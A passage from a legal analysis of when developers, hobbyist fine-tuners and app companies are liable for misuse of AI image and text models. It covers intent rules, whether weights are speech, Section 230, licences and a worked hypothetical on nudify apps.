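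A distributor who challenges a law against encouraging the misuse of AI can therefore expect a court to read an intent requirement into it, which saves the law but narrows it. Living in the country illegally is often only a civil violation, and Hansen argued that the government can't punish people for encouraging civil violations. Barrett left that question open because the law would have survived Hansen's challenge anyway. Much of the misuse of AI models is also only a civil wrong, including most unauthorised imitation of voices. The copyright rule on inducing infringement is less vulnerable to this argument than a criminal statute would be, because it leads mainly to damages.

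### Using a distributor's words against it

A distributor can object that a court relying on its adverts is punishing it for what it said. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), where a longer sentence depended on proof that the defendant had chosen his victim by race. The Court held that the First Amendment doesn't prevent the use of speech as evidence of motive or intent. If a developer tells customers that its model will forge a bank's letters, the developer is liable for supplying the model for forgery, and the statement helps to prove that purpose.

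The free speech objection is stronger when the words only express opinions. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because prosecutors had told the jury about the defendant's membership in a racist prison gang, which was unrelated to his crime. By analogy, a fine-tuner's posts denouncing copyright are poor evidence that he built a particular model for infringement, and a judge should hesitate to rely on them. But the judge can use a post recommending that model to people who want to copy a named illustrator, because it is about the product.

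### Whether model weights are speech

Free-speech arguments about the model itself start from three appeals court decisions. In *Bernstein* (1999) and *Junger* (2000), professors who wanted to publish encryption programs persuaded the courts that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, can be speech. The *Bernstein* opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it before the case ended. *Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the code conveyed information to programmers, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban was aimed at what the code made a computer do.

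The Third Circuit considered whether the First Amendment protects computer code in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). Defense Distributed publishes files for printing guns at home, and New Jersey makes it a crime to supply such files to unlicensed residents. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether code is protected, a court has to look at its technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. The court upheld the dismissal of the company's suit because the company had not explained what its files did or expressed, and had turned down a chance to do so. It did not decide whether gun files in general are speech.

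In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that the appeals courts disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

Weights do poorly on most of the Third Circuit's factors. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that even a skilled engineer can't tell what billions of numbers mean by reading them, whereas anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code that trains a small model. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run them. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who publishes a model as a protest against regulation. He also accepts that restricting weights might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, much as a ban on a video game would, but replies that most of them use hosted models and don't need the weights.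 That reply is less persuasive for people who run their own models because hosted ones refuse their requests, such as a novelist writing murder scenes.

The best argument on the other side is that a language model differs from a file for printing a gun because its function is to produce text. An article in Lawfare argues that because such models are trained on speech, rules aimed at them deserve strict scrutiny, under which a government must show that a rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) makes a similar case for a model's output. Courts have not resolved the question. In 2025 a Florida judge refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character.ai on First Amendment grounds, and the parties later settled.

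The argument that model weights are speech helps distributors much less under a purpose rule than under a capability rule. *Hit Man* was a book, and so clearly speech, but its publisher still lost the free-speech argument because of what it had intended. New Jersey's law, a capability rule, covers any qualifying file that someone "may" use to print a gun. It survived a vagueness challenge because it is limited to a narrow class of files. A law against weights that someone may use to commit fraud would have no such limit.

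### Section 230 and text that a model wrote

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from someone else. It gives no protection for information that the service created or developed, even in part. Under the usual "material contribution" test, a service counts as a developer if it contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

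The Ninth Circuit applied that test in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then filtered listings by their answers. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content in those answers. The site kept its protection for an open text box where users could write whatever they liked.

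In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, ruled in two cases about fraudulent share adverts on Facebook that differed mainly in Meta's contribution. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, compares them. In *Suddeth* the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had shown the adverts to more people, and Seeborg dismissed the claim because the scammers had written the adverts. In *Bouck* the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the false text and pictures. Seeborg let that case go ahead, writing that the tools would not have produced the wording without the scammers' inspiration but that it was "still the creation of Meta".

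Baran, Kim and Halberstadter object that an AI tool is neutral, because its output depends on what the user types and it works the same way whatever the user's purpose. They are right when a scammer types a false promise and the tool only improves the grammar, because the lie is still the scammer's. The argument is much weaker when the tool invents a happy investor and writes his testimonial. It fails almost completely for nudify apps, because the customer provides an ordinary photograph and the software produces the illegal content.

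Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) treats whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content as an open question, and notes an earlier ruling that a platform does not lose its protection by using AI to moderate posts. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that Section 230 "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content. Companies seem wary of relying on it. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had linked him to embezzlement, the company won under ordinary defamation law without invoking Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI had no reason to risk a bad ruling.

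Getting past Section 230 can create another problem for a plaintiff. Once the *Bouck* plaintiffs argued that Meta helped write the false adverts, their case became a claim about false statements in the sale of shares. Seeborg dismissed it in June because federal law bars most such class actions under state law. A studio that says an image service itself created an infringing picture won't face that obstacle, because it is claiming direct infringement.

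### Who else in the chain can use Section 230

A developer's adverts, feature names and instructions are its own words, so Section 230 doesn't protect it from a claim based on them. Section 230 also doesn't help a fine-tuner who publishes a file he made himself. The host of that file has a much better defence, because somebody else made it.

Affiliates' posts are a harder case, because other people write them for pay. In *FTC v. LeadClick* (2016), a federal appeals court denied Section 230 protection to a company whose affiliates had advertised slimming products on fake news sites. LeadClick knew about the sites and told affiliates how to change them. A nudify site that sends its affiliates suggested wording would probably also lose its protection, while one that only pays commission has a reasonable argument for keeping it.

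Even where Section 230 applies, it has several exceptions:

- **Intellectual property.** It does not limit intellectual property law, so it is no defence to copyright or patent inducement. Appeals courts disagree about state laws. The Ninth Circuit counts only federal intellectual property, while the Third Circuit has allowed a claim under a state law protecting a person's likeness. A singer suing a host under Tennessee's ELVIS Act would much prefer the Third Circuit's view.
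- **Federal crimes.** It does not prevent a federal prosecution, so it would not have helped the sellers of StealthGenie or pcTattletale. Most courts limit this exception to prosecutions. The teenagers suing xAI under Masha's Law may therefore still have to show that xAI's software made the images.
- **State law.** A state prosecution gets no such exception if it conflicts with Section 230.

Section 230 has also become less useful as a way to end a case early. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeals from rulings that had denied it protection, rejecting its argument that it could appeal them before the case ended (Nguyen 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). Masnick complained on Techdirt that the decision turns an immunity from lawsuits into a defence against liability, and that stopping weak cases early was the whole point of the law.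 His criticism has force for small hosts, who may not be able to afford years of litigation before they can appeal. The decision substantially helps plaintiffs who need evidence of purpose, because they may see a company's internal messages before an appeals court considers Section 230.

A purpose requirement sometimes makes a Section 230 defence unnecessary. In 2025 the social network X argued that Section 230 overrode a Minnesota law on election deepfakes. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed the argument because the law did not threaten X, which therefore had no standing. The law punishes people who share a deepfake intending to hurt a candidate or sway an election, and X's own papers showed that it was indifferent to why users posted deepfakes.

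### What an acceptable-use policy proves

Almost every commercial AI company forbids unlawful use in its terms. If the company enforces the ban, the terms help to show that it did not want the misuse, as Cox's warnings to its subscribers did. If it ignores the ban, the terms are very weak evidence of what it intended. If its adverts contradict the ban, as pcTattletale's "catch a cheater" banner did, a court will probably give more weight to the adverts, because customers see them before they buy and hardly anyone reads the terms.

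A detailed policy can also help the other side. A company whose policy forbids "removing clothing from photographs of real people" can't easily say later that it never imagined such a use. The prohibition is evidence of knowledge, though not of purpose.

Victims sometimes try to enforce the terms themselves. The *Bouck* plaintiffs argued that Meta had broken its contract by allowing fraudulent adverts that its own rules prohibited. Seeborg rejected that claim because the rules bound users and Meta had never promised to take any particular step to enforce them.

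xAI's terms show how hard it is to judge enforcement from outside. In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to make child abuse images. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over what its system produced. The suit is evidence that xAI objects to this use. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because xAI sued while it was defending itself against several claims about the same kind of image, so it had a good reason to appear strict. The 50,000 accounts it says it suspended are better evidence, especially if many of the suspensions came before the lawsuits.

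xAI's users may not even be bound by its terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports an August 2026 ruling that neither Grok's sign-up screen nor its chat screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them. In October a second California judge reached the same conclusion about the sign-up page, in the case of a man who had opened an account in March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026). Both rulings were about where users could sue, not about misuse. But a company that hid its rules from users can't get much credit for having discouraged them.

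### Licences that may bind nobody

The publisher of open weights can't suspend users, so its licence is often the only sign that it objected to misuse. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that these "responsible use" licences are enforceable. A software licence normally gets its force from copyright, because anyone who copies the program without permission infringes. Model weights are probably not copyrightable, because they are purely functional and produced by an automatic process, so a downloader may not need a licence. The publisher would then have to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who agreed to the terms, not someone who got the file from a friend. Copyright law may also override state-law contracts that restrict the copying of material copyright doesn't protect.

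When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model creator had gone to court for damages or an injunction under such terms. xAI has since done so in its case against Harwood, but that case concerns a hosted service with account records and offers little guidance on downloaded weights. The two professors only partly regret the weakness of these licences, because they worry that enforceable ones would let companies stop honest research and competition. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

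A publisher can still cite an unenforceable licence as evidence of its intent. The licence shouldn't count for much, because it is easy to add and the publisher may have copied it from the parent model. It should count for even less if a statute requires the wording, as California's AI Transparency Act does for some licence terms. Deleting a restriction is stronger evidence of intent. If a fine-tuner republishes a model and removes only the clause against sexual images of real people, the fine-tuner will have to explain why.

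### Free and non-commercial release

Whether it matters that a model was free depends on the legal test.

| Test | Does a free release help the distributor? |
|---|---|
| Copyright inducement | Only as evidence, since profit can support other proof of purpose |
| Vicarious copyright liability | Yes, if the distributor gains nothing financially from the infringement |
| Aiding and abetting | Only as evidence of how much the distributor wanted the wrong to succeed |
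| Federal paraphernalia law | Partly, since it covers selling, but also mailing, importing and exporting |
| Lock-breaking statute | Not in a civil suit, though criminal penalties require a financial motive |
| New Jersey's gun-file law | No, since it covers distribution "by any means" |
| Consumer protection law | Often, since it governs trade or commerce |
| EU ban on sexual deepfake systems | Only if the release was not part of a commercial activity |

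The difference arises because some of these laws regulate businesses and others target a kind of harm. A consumer statute governs how companies treat the public, so it may not cover a student who posts a model for free. But a gun printed from a free file is as dangerous as one printed from a paid file. Free speech law also treats offers to give away something illegal like offers to sell it. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), a case about offers of child abuse images, the Supreme Court thought it would be odd if a government could ban offers to sell illegal drugs but not offers to give them away.

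A free release can still be commercial, as Grokster's advertising business showed. In the earlier Napster case, the Ninth Circuit found a financial benefit although the service had hardly any revenue, because its future income depended on attracting more users. A start-up that gives away weights to impress investors could face the same argument. The EU AI Act also counts a supply as commercial if it is part of a business, even when nobody pays. The Act exempts much free and open-source AI, but not systems that fall under its prohibitions, so an open licence would not protect a company that released a nudify model.

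If a hobbyist makes no money from a model, the plaintiff loses one kind of evidence and sometimes a whole claim. A court will still want to know why he made it. Someone who spent weeks, unpaid, training a model that does only one thing presumably wanted people to use it for that.

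## Weighing the evidence and deciding: three distributors of the same model

A student who trains a single-purpose model without pay and a company that sells a nudify app leave very different evidence. The same evidence can also settle a case under one law and be irrelevant under another. To decide whether a distributor is liable, an investigator has to judge how strongly each piece of evidence proves purpose and how far the law depends on purpose.

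### Ranking the evidence

Evidence is strong proof of purpose if a distributor without that purpose would rarely leave such evidence. The table ranks eight kinds of evidence on that basis.

| Evidence, strongest first | Where it counts | Best innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts and instructions for the wrong | Nearly every purpose rule, plus the advertising bans | An affiliate or junior employee wrote them without approval |
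| Internal messages | Inducement, aiding and abetting, "sole intent" | The writer was joking, or was raising a risk so that someone would fix it |
| Design choices that only help the wrong | Inducement, "tailored to infringement", the lock-breaking law, Britain's "made or adapted" offence | The feature has a lawful use that outsiders have missed |
| Audience targeting | Inducement, aiding and abetting | Lawful customers use the same forums, or software chose the audience |
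| Pricing and affiliate deals | Vicarious liability, the paraphernalia law's sales ratio; support for inducement | The feature costs more to run, and every business earns more from more use |
| Missing safeguards | The EU ban; support for inducement | Filters cost money and block lawful pictures |
| Share of harmful use | The paraphernalia law, "tailored to infringement", Tennessee's "primary purpose or function" | Customers found a use that the distributor never wanted |
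| Bare capability | Minnesota's nudification law | Any general model can do it |

Adverts and instructions prove purpose, and for inducement they are also the active step. A claimant can collect them before suing. Justice Souter wrote in *Grokster* that people who broke the law are likely to be among those who read the message. Instructions don't have to be in writing. Souter cited older patent cases in which a seller's staff had demonstrated an infringing use, or its promotional film had shown one. A support agent who makes a screen recording to show a customer how to undress someone in a photograph has done much the same.

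Internal messages can show a company's purpose more plainly than any advert, but a claimant rarely has them at the start, and one employee's remark may not reflect what the company wanted. Suppose a product manager writes, "people will use this on their exes." The exchange is strong evidence of purpose if the next message discusses what to charge those people, but it is evidence that the company cared about the harm if the next message asks for a filter. An investigator who quotes only the first message has misused it.

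Audience targeting ranks above pricing because the Supreme Court gave it more weight than revenue in *Grokster*. An affiliate deal ranks higher if the distributor wrote the affiliate's advert.

Missing safeguards rank low as evidence of intent because so many innocent developers lack them too. About 70% of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested blocked none of the nude swaps the researchers tried. Suppose one app in 20 exists to undress people and none of these apps has a filter. Out of 100 apps, the five bad ones and about 67 of the 95 innocent ones would then lack a filter. An app without a filter would have a 7% chance of being a bad one, compared with 5% before anyone checked.

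A template called "AI remove clothes" is much better evidence. If half the bad apps have one, and only one innocent app in 1,000 does, finding it raises the chance that an app is bad from 5% to 96%. Courts don't calculate like this, and most of these figures are invented, but the difference in strength is real.

Several weak pieces of evidence may also have a single cause, so a long list of them can look more damning than it is. For example, an app without filters will attract more abuse whether or not its owner wanted any, so the missing filter and the high share of abuse are partly the same evidence.

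A claim that depends on purpose will probably fail if its only evidence is in the last three rows of the table, as it would in copyright law under *Cox*. Those rows can strengthen a claim that has other evidence. These rules of thumb don't apply to laws that make safeguards, main use or capability the test.

### Three distributors

Suppose A, a developer, publishes the weights of a general image model with a filter that blocks sexual requests. Anyone who downloads the model can remove the filter. B, a hobbyist, trains an add-on file for the model on pictures of one actress and posts it for free, describing it only as a portrait file with her name. C, a company, runs A's weights on its own servers and sells an app that undresses people in photographs. C advertises to university students that they can see their classmates naked, but its terms of service forbid using anyone's picture without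 consent.

In one year, people make 50 million pictures directly with the developer's model, 100,000 with the hobbyist's file and 400,000 with the app. Abuse, meaning a sexual picture of a real person who didn't agree to it, accounts for 2% of the developer's pictures (1 million), 60% of the hobbyist's (60,000) and 95% of the app's (380,000). In a real case, nobody would have exact figures for the two downloadable files.

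Copyright inducement covers copying, and the federal paraphernalia law covers drug equipment. The first three rows of the table therefore show the result if a legislature or court applied the same rules to fake sexual images. The other rows show the result under existing law.

| Test | A: developer (2%) | B: hobbyist (60%) | C: app company (95%) | Effect of the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable | Affects damages only |
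| Tailored to the wrong | Not liable | Not liable | Probably liable | Decisive |
| Paraphernalia factors | Not liable | Possibly liable | Liable | Very important |
| Aiding and abetting | Not liable | Not liable without helping a particular wrongdoer | Probably liable | Helps to prove knowledge |
| Texas "sole intent" law | Not liable | Probably not liable | Probably liable, unless it cures the violation in time | Small |
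| EU ban | Depends on its safeguards | Probably outside the Act, as a hobby | Liable | Helps to show that abuse was foreseeable |
| Minnesota capability rule | Possibly liable | Unclear | Liable | None, but the number of abusive pictures sets the maximum penalty |

The developer is not liable under the purpose rules, because it made a general tool, tried to prevent the abuse and encouraged none of it. The result would be the same without the filter, unless other evidence showed that the developer wanted the abuse.

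The app company is nearly as easy a case. It asks people in its adverts to commit the wrong, and its terms don't help because every advert contradicts them. For aiding and abetting, a claimant would still have to deal with *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, where the defendants treated wrongdoers like any other customer. The app company doesn't give any customer special treatment either, but only because it built the whole service for people who want to commit the wrong. A student whose photograph was put through the app could also argue that the company made the picture itself and is directly liable.

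The hobbyist is the hard case. The neutral description is no evidence of an unlawful purpose, and the actress's name shows only that the file makes images of her. An investigator should start with the training pictures. If they are red-carpet photographs, almost nothing supports the inducement claim. If half of them are older fakes of her naked, the hobbyist chose to train the file to make more, and the result probably changes.

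The eight factors that the U.S. Code lists for drug paraphernalia divide the three distributors in a similar way. Instructions, descriptive material and advertising count heavily against the app company but not against the others. Display also counts against the company if it puts the undressing tool on its first screen. Nearly all its sales come from that tool, and it is hard to imagine a legitimate supplier of such a tool. The hobbyist has no sales to compare. That leaves how people use the file, and the 60% figure counts against the hobbyist. Free distribution might not help, because the statute also bans using "any other facility of interstate commerce" to transport paraphernalia, and a similar law for AI files would presumably cover the internet. But prosecutors would also have to prove that the hobbyist knew how people were likely to use the file, and the hobbyist may have seen only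 a download count.

### When the percentage decides the case

Liability for inducement doesn't require a minimum percentage of abusive pictures. If only 3% of the app's pictures were abusive and the adverts were the same, the company would still be liable for that 3%. The developer isn't liable for its million abusive pictures, although that is more than twice as many as the app's.

A claim that a product is tailored to a wrong depends on how much of the product's use is lawful. In *Grokster*, the film and music companies asked the Supreme Court to rule that a product people use "principally" to infringe gets no protection, but the Court did not decide the question. The hobbyist's file would have failed that test, because 60% of its use is unlawful. It easily passes under existing law, because the 40% that is lawful is far more than the roughly 9% of Betamax recording that had the copyright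 owners' consent.

The app's 5% lawful use is probably too low. Justices Breyer and Ginsburg disagreed about whether Grokster's 10% was enough, but both looked for a reasonable prospect that lawful use would grow, so they would also consider whether the app's 5% is likely to rise.

Where the main use matters, the result can depend on whether one counts people or pictures. Suppose 1,000 people downloaded the hobbyist's file. A hundred of them made 600 abusive pictures each, and the other 900 made about 44 ordinary ones each. Then about 60% of the pictures are abusive, but 90% of the downloaders made no abusive pictures. The Supreme Court's interpretation of the paraphernalia law depends on what customers generally do, which favours counting people, but an expert witness for the prosecution would count pictures.

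The relevant share also depends on which wrong one measures. Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the question would be whether the file's main function is to produce the actress's likeness without authorisation. Her ordinary portraits would then also count against the hobbyist, and the share would be close to 100%.

For aiding and abetting, a high percentage helps to prove what the distributor knew about a particular customer. In the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision, Justice Sotomayor gave the example of someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. A court could find that the person who handed it over intended to help, even without wanting anyone shot. At 95%, the app company can be nearly certain about each new customer, while the hobbyist can't be certain about any downloader and never deals with them. Sotomayor wrote only for herself and Justice Jackson, but her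 example comes from ordinary tort law, which state courts can still follow.

Percentages of abusive use matter least in Minnesota, where the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* sets a penalty of up to $500,000 for each use. If one in 1,000 of the abusive pictures fell under the law, the developer would face up to $500 million, the app company up to $190 million and the hobbyist up to $30 million. The developer would face the largest penalty even though it tried to prevent abuse. A court could avoid this by holding that a developer with a working filter doesn't "allow" nudification.

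The hobbyist can also argue that the same law's definition of "nudify" does not cover the file. To "nudify" means to show an intimate part that was not in "an original unaltered image" of the person. The app's customers upload such an image, but someone using the hobbyist's file types a sentence and gets a new picture, and the only originals are the photographs in the training data. The argument might fail because the definition covers images that a program has "generated", but legislators seem to have been thinking of apps that alter a photograph.

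The final text of the EU ban, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026, and companies had until December 2 to comply. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a system that is not meant for such material but lacks adequate safeguards falls under the ban only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

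People make a million abusive pictures a year, so the developer can hardly say that abuse was unforeseeable. "Reproducible" should exclude a picture that one user got once with a strange prompt, but it should include pictures that anyone can make after deleting the filter. The developer's case therefore depends on whether a removable filter is a reasonable measure for downloadable weights, which regulators have yet to settle.

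ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* reports that the EU caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the smaller of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover. If the app company charged $0.31 a picture, the average that Gibson and colleagues found on nudify sites, it would take in $124,000 a year. Its maximum fine would be less than $9,000, so the order to stop would matter far more.

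### The app after it deletes its adverts

Suppose the app company now takes down its adverts, rebrands as a photo editor and adds tools for cropping and colour. It keeps the undressing tool but calls it "Outfit remover". Most of its customers are the same as before.

If anyone saved the old adverts, the company is still liable for pictures that customers made while the adverts were running. The adverts are also evidence of what the company intended afterwards, because a court can infer that a business which keeps the same tool and the same customers has kept the same aim. The inference weakens with time and with real changes to the product. Messages about why the company changed its name would be especially useful, because "the card company is asking questions" would suggest that its aim had stayed the same, while "we're getting out of this business" would suggest that it had changed.

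Without the old adverts, the inducement claim would rest on the tool's name and whatever the company paid affiliates to say. That may still be enough, since somebody chose to build the tool and name it. It would be harder to prove that the product is tailored to the wrong, because the company can argue that use of its cropping and colour correction features will grow. A claimant should then ask the court to treat the undressing tool as a product in its own right, as the judge did with NVIDIA's download scripts.

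Removing the advertising helps the distributor less under the paraphernalia factors, because the sales figures and the customers' behaviour haven't changed. If 90% of the revenue still comes from the undressing tool, a court would probably reach the same result as before.

The new name helps the company most in Texas, where the law requires a "sole" intent and real editing tools that people use are evidence of a second one. The company could also try to use the 60-day cure period. To do so, it must provide a written statement that it has cured the violation, with documents showing how, and change its internal policies to prevent another. Changing the name alone would not meet those conditions. If the company breaches the written statement, it owes $10,000 to $12,000 for each breach, and a continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. A company that removes the tool within the 60 days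 pays nothing, however many pictures it has already sold.

In Minnesota the renaming would end only the separate violation of advertising the service, because the app still undresses people. In the European Union, the company might persuade a regulator that undressing is no longer the app's intended purpose, but it would still be in violation because the result is foreseeable and reproducible and the app has no safeguards against it.

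In a sincere reform, the company deletes the tool, adds a filter, tests it and turns away the customers who came for undressing. Abuse falls from 95% to, say, 3%, and revenue at first falls by almost as much. An investigator can't distinguish this from the cosmetic change by reading the new home page, but anyone can do so in a minute by uploading an AI-generated picture of an invented person.

### Common mistakes

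It is easy to mistake what a model can do for what its publisher wanted. An investigator might download the developer's weights, delete the filter, make a fake nude of an invented person and attach it to a complaint. The picture shows what the model does after the investigator changed it. That could matter under Minnesota's law or the EU's, but it doesn't show the developer's purpose.

Posts by strangers mislead in a different way. Suppose a forum about sexual fakes contains 500 pictures made with the developer's model, and 300 are abusive. That doesn't make 60% of the model's use abusive, because people who use it to illustrate a school newsletter don't post there. The posts can prove that particular users did wrong, but they are evidence against the developer only if it paid for them, reposted them or replied with help.

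Hindsight is harder to notice. The 60% figure for the hobbyist's file became available only at the end of the year, and nobody had used the file on the day it was uploaded. An old message that "the guys are going to love this one" sounds sinister after a scandal, but may have meant nothing in particular when it was sent. It helps to date every piece of evidence and judge each act by what the distributor knew at the time. Later knowledge can still matter. Under a law modelled on the paraphernalia statute, a hobbyist who uploads a new version after learning about the abuse is in a worse position than before, although in copyright law *Cox* would still protect someone who merely left the old file up.

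Many investigations go wrong because nobody saved the adverts. Companies can delete them quickly, and a claimant who complains before saving copies may prompt them to do so. Each copy should include the whole advert, the page it leads to, the link with its tracking code, the account that placed it and the date. A second person should repeat the capture from another device, because some apps show different content to different visitors. Requests that the company and the advertising platform preserve their own records of the wording, audience and payments should wait until both captures are done.

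The hobbyist's neutral description should count for almost nothing, either for or against the hobbyist. It may be neutral because the hobbyist is an ordinary fan or because the host deletes files with franker descriptions, and it fits both explanations equally well.

### What an honest distributor can do and document

Most of these precautions take little effort before release and are hard to reconstruct afterwards. The Texas law contains a useful checklist. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general may demand a general description of the system's purpose and intended use, training data, inputs and outputs, performance measures, known limitations, and monitoring after release. A developer who writes and dates those few pages before publishing a model has evidence of its own purpose from before it faced a lawsuit.

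Texas law also gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own adversarial testing or through feedback from others. A violation found by internal review qualifies too, provided the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for generative AI. The company's records should show what the testers tried, how often the model failed and what the company changed.

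ComplexDiscovery reports that the EU regulation's introductory notes list refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls and content filtering as examples of safeguards, not as a required checklist. Someone who hosts a model can use all of them. A publisher of weights should concentrate on safeguards that a downloader can't just switch off, such as refusal training and the choice of training images. Further training can remove even refusal training, so a sensible publisher would say this openly in its records and explain why it released the model anyway.

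Marketing needs the same attention as the model. Arnold & Porter expects product design, internal and external messaging, and the way a company presents its service to be critical in judging AI companies (*Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox*, 2026). A distributor should therefore review every advert, feature name, sample picture, template and search keyword before it goes out, and ask what a customer who followed it would be doing. It should also give affiliates and influencers written rules, check what they post, and stop paying those who break the rules. If MiniMax did pay Instagram users for superhero clips, as alleged, a review like this would have caught it.

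Terms of service help only a distributor that enforces them, so a hosted service should log the complaints it receives, the accounts it closes and how long it takes to act. These records help even if the numbers are small, as long as they are accurate.

Staff should be free to write about risks. Lawyers sometimes advise against it because an email predicting abuse looks bad in court. But most purpose rules don't impose liability for knowledge alone, and a record of someone raising a problem and someone else fixing it is among the best evidence a company can have. The advice makes more sense under laws like California's AB 621, where recklessness is enough for liability, but even there the main danger is a warning that nobody acted on.

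The hobbyist has fewer options, because nobody can recall a file after release. The best is to ask the actress for permission, or to train on someone who agrees. A hobbyist who does neither can at least list the training pictures, test whether the file makes nudes and retrain it if it does, refuse in writing any requests for sexual versions, and release the file on a host that makes people request access. These precautions would not satisfy Tennessee's law if the file's main function is still to copy her likeness without permission. A hobbyist who learns of widespread abuse should take the file down and record when and why. Most copyright and criminal tests don't require this, but a judge who has to guess at the hobbyist's purpose will probably notice it.
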